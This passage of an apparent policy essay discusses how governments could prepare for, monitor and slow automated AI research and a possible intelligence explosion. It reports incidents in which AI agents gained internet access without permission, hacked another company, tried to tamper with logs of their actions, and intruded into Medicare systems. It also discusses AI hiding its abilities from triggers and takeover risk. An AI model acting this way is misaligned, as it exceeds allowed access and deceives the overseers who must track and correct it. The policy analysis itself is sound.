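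Trained staff, stockpiles and rehearsed plans shorten the time it takes to carry out a decision. The COVID-19 vaccines owed much of their speed to work done beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that at least a few people become experts in each grand challenge, even those that seem far off. These preparations need upkeep because staff leave and supplies expire. Plans need rehearsal because one that looks complete on paper can still depend on an official who has no authority to sign the order.

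Resilience reduces the harm if institutions respond late. To protect against engineered germs, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment and fitting indoor spaces with far-UVC lamps, which use a form of ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. These would help whether a germ came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature, so they are good candidates for low-regret measures, which are worth their cost even if no intelligence explosion comes.

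Other preparations keep decisions reversible, as Collingridge advised. A government can give a new rule an expiry date, buy AI systems from several suppliers, and make sure staff can still run an essential service by hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries agree, at least temporarily, not to send missions beyond the Solar System without wide international approval. The agreement would leave open the question of who may use other stars and prevent the first country to get there from deciding it alone.

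A common objection to acting early is that the first rules will be wrong and hard to undo. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from February 2026, says that even in its most cautious scenario, automated AI research could bring noticeably better models every one or two months, compared with every three or four at the time. But it opposes binding safety standards for now, arguing that officials probably could not design standards that improve on what companies already do and might well make safety worse. It also expects advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and what people want from them. It proposes instead that private auditors, under public oversight, check whether companies follow their own safety plans, much as accountants check financial statements.

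This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules years ahead. It applies less to deciding in advance who may inspect an AI company, who may order it to stop and when the order expires, because those decisions depend much less on which safety methods turn out to work. Auditing also needs early preparation, because auditors have to learn the work and companies have to give them access.

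Some bad rules are harder to undo than others. The EU quickly postponed AI Act duties that companies had found difficult. A rule is likely to be harder to repeal when it benefits someone powerful, as when a licensing scheme protects established companies from new competitors. An expiry date helps here because the companies must win a new vote to keep the rule. But an expiry date also lets opponents end a good rule by delaying its renewal, so it is risky for safeguards against irreversible harm.

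### A twelve-month window

An invented example shows how these preparations combine. Suppose that AI enables a new kind of cyberattack on water systems, and that serious harm begins 12 months after the first clear sign. A country with no preparation needs 12 months to notice the sign, 12 to decide on a response and 12 to build it. A country with good monitoring and agreed triggers needs only one month to notice and one to decide. Because it has also trained engineers and tested its plans, it can build the response in six months.

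| | Months to notice | Months to decide | Months to build | Total | Harm after 12 months | Harm after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared country | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 24 months late | 33 months late |
| Prepared country | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 months early | 5 months late |

In the 12-month case, the prepared country succeeds only because it has shortened all three stages. If building the response still took 12 months, the country would need 14 months in total and be two months late.

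The last column shows what happens if AI progress runs four times as fast, which shortens the window to three months. The prepared country takes two months to notice and decide, leaving one month for work that takes six. Only measures already in place can help it before the harm begins. These might include manual controls for the pumps, offline copies of essential software, and an official who can order the systems disconnected the same day. Any speedup beyond 1.5 times makes the eight-month response late, and at twice the speed it is two months late.

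A late response can still help. If damage builds up at a steady rate, the prepared country suffers five months of it in the fast case, and the unprepared one suffers 33. Backup supplies that halved the monthly damage would cut the prepared country's total to the equivalent of two and a half months. But if the harm cannot be undone, as when criminals have already copied a stolen model, responding five months late may be little better than responding 33 months late.

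How much time governments have to respond may also depend on when the danger appears. In a November 2026 post for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that recent evidence that advanced AI will arrive sooner is also evidence that an intelligence explosion is more likely, a connection he says many people overlook. If he is right, governments should expect less time to prepare and less time to respond once the signs appear.

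### Planning without a reliable forecast

Governments don't know how much time they will have to act, and experts disagree about the odds. Planners call this deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, uses the term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Planners can then look for measures that do tolerably well across many futures, because it is risky to choose the best plan for the single most likely one.

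One way to compare plans is by regret, which is a plan's loss in a given future minus the loss under the best available plan for that future. The losses in this table are invented and include the cost of each plan.

| Plan | AI stalls | AI improves steadily | Intelligence explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Low-regret measures | 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Emergency mobilisation | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

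Waiting is best if AI stalls, and mobilisation is best if there is an explosion. But low-regret measures are never more than 10 worse than the best plan, while each of the other plans can be much worse. If we ignore steady improvement for simplicity, low-regret measures also have the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of an explosion is between about 9% and 78%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 15% and an enthusiast who puts it at 70% could therefore choose the same plan.

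The answer could change with different losses. Low-regret measures still result in a loss of 50 in an intelligence explosion, and if that loss represents an irreversible catastrophe, the result is not tolerable. People can use this method to act without agreeing on the odds, but they still have to argue about how bad each outcome would be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give similar advice without the calculation. They favour measures that improve decisions in many areas, as well as narrower ones that look good in many possible futures. They also want decision-makers to be ready to change their minds, even about fundamental things. A plan can allow for this by stating which signs would call for a change. Under London's long-term plan for Thames flood defences, for example, officials monitor sea level and other indicators so that they can bring work forward or delay it. The sea rises slowly enough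 to give them years of warning, but AI may not, so plans for AI need to respond to signs that appear earlier relative to the danger.

Most of the preparations described here are for the period before the singularity, so they avoid the deeper objection, suggested by Vinge's view, that nobody can plan for a world in which every present model fails. *Which questions can't we punt?* similarly limits planning to a "foresight horizon". It cautions against plans that start from a very distant future and work backwards, because too much would change along the way. It proposes looking only as far as the medium term, perhaps until the world economy has grown a hundredfold, to learn what condition the world should be in when AI takes over much of the thinking.

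People can often improve that condition without knowing what comes later. Someone in 1925 could not have predicted the atomic bomb in detail, but could have seen the value of stronger ways to settle disputes between countries. Vinge's objection still partly applies, since a measure that seems harmless now could turn out badly in a world nobody foresaw. This is another reason to prefer reversible preparations.

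### Systems beyond human control

The most pessimistic objection is that no preparation would work against an AI system that people could not control. A system that understood the triggers might hide its abilities to avoid setting them off, and stockpiled masks would not stop it for long. If people had lost control completely, most of the measures in this section would probably fail.

The objection that nobody can control a superintelligent system is a reason to prepare before one exists. If this is right, people have to avoid building one until somebody can control it. They need ways to detect attempts to build one, legal powers to stop those attempts, and agreements between countries, all of which take time to set up.

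The value of the other preparations depends on how likely a takeover is. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes MacAskill as putting the risk at, for example, 1% to 40%. He recommends many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. If preparing for the other challenges matters only when no takeover happens, it matters in 99% of cases at the low end of his range and in 60% at the high end. Its expected value is therefore about two fifths lower at the high end, but still substantial. Someone who put the risk at 90% would have much more reason to concentrate on preventing a takeover.

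Experts cannot yet rule out either success or failure in controlling superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thought the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. Control could also fail in stages, starting with systems that people can still shut down. Monitoring, offline backups and the power to disconnect a system could then limit the damage and give developers a chance to correct the fault before they build a more capable system.

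## What have governments prepared so far?

By late November 2026, governments had some ways to learn how far companies had automated AI research, but they were much less prepared to act on what they learned. A California law required AI companies to publish their safety plans, and the European Commission could make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. The American federal government relied mostly on voluntary promises and new task forces.

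### Three priorities

Governments might have very little time. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A measure that takes six months to set up would then arrive after five years' worth of progress at the present pace. The calculation assumes that r, the returns to research effort, stays between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of central estimates for three areas of AI research. Those estimates are very uncertain, so the result is a demanding test for governments and not a forecast.

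Chan and colleagues' first priority is to find out how far companies have automated their research. They want companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors, and they name indicators for three purposes.

| What governments need to know | Indicators | What outsiders could see by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an intelligence explosion likely? | How much computing power, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress; how research spending divides among people, experiments and AI researchers | Very little |
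| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI makes; how quickly algorithms become more efficient | Figures that companies chose to publish |
| Do people still oversee the work? | How a company decides to use a new model more widely inside the firm; AI's part in important research decisions, and who checks it; incidents | Published safety plans and some incident reports |

Without the spending figures, outsiders have to estimate r from headcounts, which can overstate it. METR examined the bottlenecks at Anthropic, but thezvi points out that the company redacted that analysis.

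The second priority is to develop ways to restrain automated research if it becomes dangerous. A government could let a company continue only if the company monitors its automated research well enough, or could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. Companies could run the riskiest systems on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider and prepare these options, but don't argue for using them all now. They also want countries to decide whether and how to deter a rival from scaling up automated research. A clear warning might prevent a miscalculation, but might also lead the rival to hide its work.

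The third priority is to prepare for the consequences. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. Officials would learn to use AI safely so they could respond faster. Governments would also set legal limits on their own use of AI and make sure that citizens and civil society had AI systems good enough to help them detect and contest abuses. These safeguards matter more if the second priority succeeds, because a government could misuse its new power to stop AI research.

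### Preparing without deciding to slow down

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published proposals in response to an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies. The letter asked the American government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The institute found good evidence that companies were automating their research quickly, but thought the claims about the dangers, and about pacing as the answer, rested more on qualitative arguments. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. Slower progress could delay new medicines, and governments could regulate badly. But they also worry that if a government does nothing, a frightened public may later demand something crude, such as a ban on new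 data centres.

They therefore looked for measures that would be worth taking before anyone settles that question. Each had to meet five criteria:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
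- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

If pacing becomes necessary, the institute would start by specifying which research activities become too dangerous, and at what point. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research, protection against misuse, or new uses of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Anthropic's policy already has a threshold for the speed of progress, but Anthropic can change that policy itself.

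Six of the 23 recommendations concern verification technology, which would let rivals check that each is keeping an agreement. They include prize competitions and a data centre built so that outsiders can confirm what its chips are doing. Three others would strengthen the government's expertise. The institute wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce body that tests AI models. CAISI could then place staff inside the companies. The institute had earlier proposed expanding CAISI to 184 people.

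The largest group, with seven recommendations, would extend America's lead over China through tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and more electricity and data centres. I expect these to pass the low-regret test less easily.

A lead in AI gives more time to prepare only if the leader uses that time to work on safety. New data centres can run automated researchers as easily as hospital software. China may also be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

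Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is more sceptical of government action. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argues that officials probably couldn't yet write good binding standards, but concedes that the public mostly has to trust AI companies to automate their research safely. The laws in California and New York let companies choose their own safeguards, which critics dislike but Ball thinks may be a strength while nobody knows which safeguards work best. He takes more seriously the complaint that neither law provides a way to check that companies follow their own plans. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, people argued online about whether the company had complied.

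To support his proposal for private audits, Ball estimates with help from an AI tool that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average. The comparison makes AI auditing look somewhat better than it is, because financial auditors check accounts against principles that apply to every company, while AI auditors would check each company against a plan it wrote itself, so a weak plan could pass.

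The Institute for Progress partly answers Ball's objection by proposing that CAISI write guidelines with the companies, without anyone committing to follow them yet. Engineers would then help set the thresholds. But companies could ignore voluntary guidelines, so Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider binding requirements.

### What existed by November 2026

The main measures differed widely in legal force. Embedded evaluators, listed under information, are independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal data.

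| Function | Measure | Date | Legal force | Could it help within months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force since January 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Binding | Partly, because neither requires indicators of automation |
| Information | Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, while companies cooperate |
| Authority | European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Binding | Yes for models on the EU market, doubtful for internal use |
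| Coordination | White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary | Only if companies cooperate |
| Coordination | US–China incident channel | Announced in September 2026 | Political promise | For passing on warnings, but not for agreeing limits |
| Coordination | Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October 2026 | Advisory | Unlikely before its first report |
| Capacity | UK AI Security Institute | Founded in November 2023 | No power over companies | For testing models, but not for stopping them |

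### Reporting laws and outside evaluators

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. If AI progress became ten times as fast, each summary would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. New York has a similar law. The Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Toner and colleagues had pointed out the same gap in January, in their report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

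The laws also miss some serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The Institute for Progress says neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

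Bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would cover an internal model that showed it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. A third bill would protect employees who report dangers. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

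The Institute for Progress and OpenAI disagree about whether the law should require companies to publish indicators of automation. The Institute would leave this to employees and industry bodies, and reserve legal requirements for information about risk management. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the law should require AI developers to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, and it gives the company's own figures. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A law that required only a single success rate would hide this variation.

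Indicators also become outdated. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Letting a regulator update the list of indicators would therefore be better than fixing particular tests in the statute.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what outside evaluators can do. It took less than three months and gave METR far more information than the state laws require companies to publish. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised, but showed why they were a good idea. He worried that the redacted details would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing them, but a much weaker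 objection to giving a regulator the full report in confidence.

Chan and colleagues suggest two models for a permanent arrangement: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In both cases, the company cannot end the inspections when it dislikes the findings. Setting up such a system for AI would take time because inspectors need training, security clearance and legal rights of access. The government could start sooner by hiring people who have already evaluated AI companies.

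### The power to stop a model

The European Commission has the strongest of these legal powers. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has already passed the law, so officials could begin a case immediately. They would still need evidence and staff able to interpret it, and companies could challenge a decision in court.

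These powers are less suited to an intelligence explosion, because its most important stages could happen inside a company. If an American developer withdrew a model from Europe while still using it in California to build the next one, Europeans would be safer from misuse of the old model, but AI research could continue at the same pace. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use for AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

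Congress had passed no equivalent law for AI models, but an American president can sometimes act quickly under older laws. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order companies to report on the training of the most powerful models within 90 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A government can therefore get information quickly if it already has the legal power, but a new president can easily end a measure that depends on the previous one.

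Stopping research would be harder than demanding reports. A data-centre operator can disconnect a customer in minutes, but may not know whether the customer is using its chips to train a model, run automated researchers or answer the public's questions. Turning everything off could interrupt services that hospitals and businesses use. Chan and colleagues therefore want operators and companies to work out beforehand how to pause specific research jobs. The Institute for Progress thinks the government could probably enforce limits at home by threatening legal action, without new technology. An agreement with China would need stronger ways to check compliance, because each country would gain by cheating.

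### The accord, the Force and the line to Beijing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such an accord can take effect quickly because Congress does not have to approve it. But nobody can enforce it in court, and the companies under the most competitive pressure have the strongest reason to interpret it loosely.

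On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, so the government's Super Intelligence bodies deal with AI in general. Five days later, he announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it and will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

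The Force has senior members who could get a decision from the president quickly, but its first task is to write a report. *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), a White Rabbit Report newsletter that relies on POLITICO's account of the charter, says the Force has 120 days to report on risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation, and may extend the deadline. If the period began with the announcement, it ends around 1 February 2027. If AI were improving ten times as fast as it is now, 120 days would bring more than three years' worth of progress at the present pace.

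The Department of Justice announced a related task force on 5 November, the day METR published its assessment. The memo behind the task force dates from 13 October, so it was not a response to METR. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its main jobs as coordinating investigations and lawsuits, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on legislation. It could help prosecutors deal with criminals who use AI, but the memo gives it no role in monitoring the speed of AI research. It also takes over the work of an earlier task force, which the department created to challenge state AI laws, according to The White Rabbit Report. The federal government may therefore try to weaken the state reporting rules before Congress replaces them.

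The midterm elections in November could change federal policy. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate technology companies. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. The committee could question companies and draft legislation, but Congress would still have to pass any bill, and the president could veto it.

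The most concrete international step was a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States announced on 25 September after a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. A channel can carry a warning within minutes, but officials first have to agree which incidents to report. If an American company lost control of an AI system, for example, the US government might hesitate to reveal a weakness that China could exploit. The Institute for Progress proposes using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. This work would probably take years, so the two countries would need to start well before a crisis.

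### Expertise and rehearsal

The UK AI Security Institute already has specialists who can test a new model within weeks, as they did with GPT-6 Astra before its release. It depends on companies for access and cannot order them to delay a release. Testing also carries risks. According to the Institute for Progress, the British institute has reported an incident similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less serious. An agency that tests dangerous systems needs secure computers and a plan for AI agents that escape the test.

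The Institute for Progress believes that the United States lacks institutions that can fully keep up with technical developments, advise political leaders and coordinate a response. More money for CAISI would help, but new staff need time to learn the work. Placing them inside AI companies before a crisis would let them learn how those companies make decisions and whom to call when something goes wrong.

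Governments have rehearsed some parts of a response. In June 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran an exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry practised responding to an attack on an AI system. In January 2025, it published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about such attacks. The guide would be useful within hours of a cyberattack, but it doesn't cover what officials should do if AI research suddenly accelerates or millions of people lose their jobs.

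Chan and colleagues therefore recommend war games about an intelligence explosion itself. The examples they cite come from research groups, including RAND and the AI Futures Project, not governments. Such a game could test whether officials would recognise the first signs, and whether they would slow AI research at home if they suspected that a rival was continuing its own.

The Institute for Progress found in August that the American government and frontier AI companies had not agreed on any guidelines for managing an explosion in capabilities caused by automated research. The institute does not expect anyone to follow such guidelines to the letter. It thinks they would be useful mostly for getting officials and companies to work through the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities, including which researchers and chips they would move to other work and how the companies would stay in business.

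## Can AI be slowed or institutions sped up?

People can narrow the gap by slowing frontier AI development or by helping institutions respond sooner. By the start of December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits on the pace of development, but no law required such limits, and each company had paused only parts of its work. Some governments had tried using AI to work faster, mostly by having it read and sort documents.

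### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published an open letter asking for the means to slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Institute for Progress later answered the letter with its recommendations. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%). Dean Ball, who had argued against binding safety standards in February and was working at OpenAI by July, also signed. He did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but thought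 it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He defines pacing as continuing to train models but taking enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that companies have done so.

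Amodei thinks slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling later ones. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, and he thinks "an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

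His plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could accept on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added the outline of a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model, let outsiders test it, and wait before using it to build its successors. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits.

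Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run rival companies, supported the September plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking post about the second essay, collects objections from the technology industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to police themselves without a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. That is a serious gap, because the power to stop a company's research would be tempting to abuse.

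### What a slowdown buys

If a dangerous capability is three years away at the present pace, halving the pace makes it six years away. In general, slowing progress to a fraction s of its present pace turns a wait of T years into one of T/s years.

| Time left at the present pace | At three quarters of the pace | At half the pace | At a quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 years | 6 years | 12 years |
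| 1 year | 1 year 4 months | 2 years | 4 years |

With three years left, developers could gain Amodei's extra year or two by slowing to between 75% and 60% of the present pace. With one year left, they would have to slow to between a half and a third. If developers with three years left waited a year before halving the pace, the remaining two years would become four, for a total of five years instead of the six they would get by halving it immediately.

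The added years help only if people use them and safety work does not slow down too. Suppose that researchers need four years to make a system safe and the system is three years away. Halving the pace of everything leaves the same amount of safety work unfinished when the system arrives, because the work now takes eight years and the system arrives in six. If only capabilities slow, the researchers finish two years early. A company that slows itself down therefore has to move people and chips into safety work.

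Noah Smith objects on Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion is possible, slowing AI would only postpone it. Halving the pace would move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Once it began, he argues, alignment research would immediately fall behind. He thinks a sufficiently frightened society could manage a slowdown, but that only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anyone could organise one.

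Smith is right that a delay is not prevention, but several useful preparations take about as long as the delay he dismisses. The EU's AI Act entered into force 40 months after the Commission proposed it. On the same schedule, a law proposed in December 2026 would enter into force in April 2030, too late for an explosion in 2028 but possibly in time for one in 2030. The first COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress worry that AI could help attackers engineer viruses before anyone can develop and distribute a defence, so even one extra year could save many lives. Smith's objection is stronger for alignment, because nobody knows whether two more years of research would be enough.

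### A speed limit on the loop

Amodei's waiting period would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. He suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days between finishing a frontier model and using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Eth and Davidson's simple model of automated research gives a rough estimate of how much waiting periods would slow AI progress. If the returns to research effort (r) are 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, software quality doubles ten times in about 26 months. If developers wait 90 days after each of the first nine doublings before using the improved software, and make no progress meanwhile, the ten doublings take about 53 months. With 14-day waits, they take about 30 months. A fixed wait has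 a larger proportional effect as progress speeds up. A 90-day wait adds half to the time for the first doubling, but more than doubles the time for any that would otherwise take less than three months.

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep doing research during each wait. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is now. The model partly supports his objection, because even with 90-day waits, ten doublings take less than the 60 months they would need at a steady six months each.

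### Demands for a halt

Others want development to stop. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal rules. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a worldwide treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

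Soares thought the employees' letter understated the danger. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or 90%. Some forecasters reached a similar view after METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi, calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

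Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if developers could not make it safe. A halt that included China would address only his worry about authoritarian states, so thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a halt that applied to everyone.

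Whether pacing is enough depends largely on evaluators being able to recognise a dangerous model before it causes serious harm. If they can, developers can proceed in steps and stop when a model fails a test. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge what a model may do later, so case-by-case approval would give companies official permission to continue dangerous work. The Medicare intrusion gives their doubt some support, since OpenAI's security team took up to 55 days to record what one of the company's agents had done.

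A halt on AI research would work less well if companies kept building data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, which would make it about six times as large after a two-year halt. Companies could then catch up quickly, and society would have to absorb two years of postponed progress in much less time. This effect would be smaller if the halt also discouraged investment, as it might, or if governments limited chip production as well as research.

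### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In 1993, Vinge gave the standard reason to doubt any slowdown. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The table below shows the problem for two companies or countries, A and B. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

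| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do. B faces the same choice and also continues, so each gets 2, when both could have gotten 3 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies soon after the employees published their letter.

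If both sides think that a reckless winner would suffer too, continuing while the other side slows might be worth only 2. Each would then prefer to slow as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so they need reassurance about each other more than the threat of punishment. The signatures from rival companies suggest that many of their staff see the situation this way, though only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Trump's remark about winning fits the prisoner's dilemma much better.

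Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can last if the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time and would catch cheating quickly. Suppose the numbers in the table are monthly payoffs and each side values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's. A cheat gets 4 a month until the other side notices and stops cooperating, and 2 a month afterwards. Honest cooperation is worth 3 throughout. Cheating that stays hidden for k months pays if

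0.9ᵏ < (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5,

which is true from seven months onwards. If AI progress makes a lead more valuable, so that secret work is worth 7 a month, the right-hand side becomes (7 − 3)/(7 − 2) = 0.8 and three months are enough. An agreement made during slow progress could therefore fail later unless inspections become more frequent.

American companies also face a legal obstacle, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Altman told his staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. But he says that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's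 3 steps to pace AI development*).

That support might come from the new Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to be more willing to pass an AI law, but they would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a Trump veto.

### What inspectors would need to see

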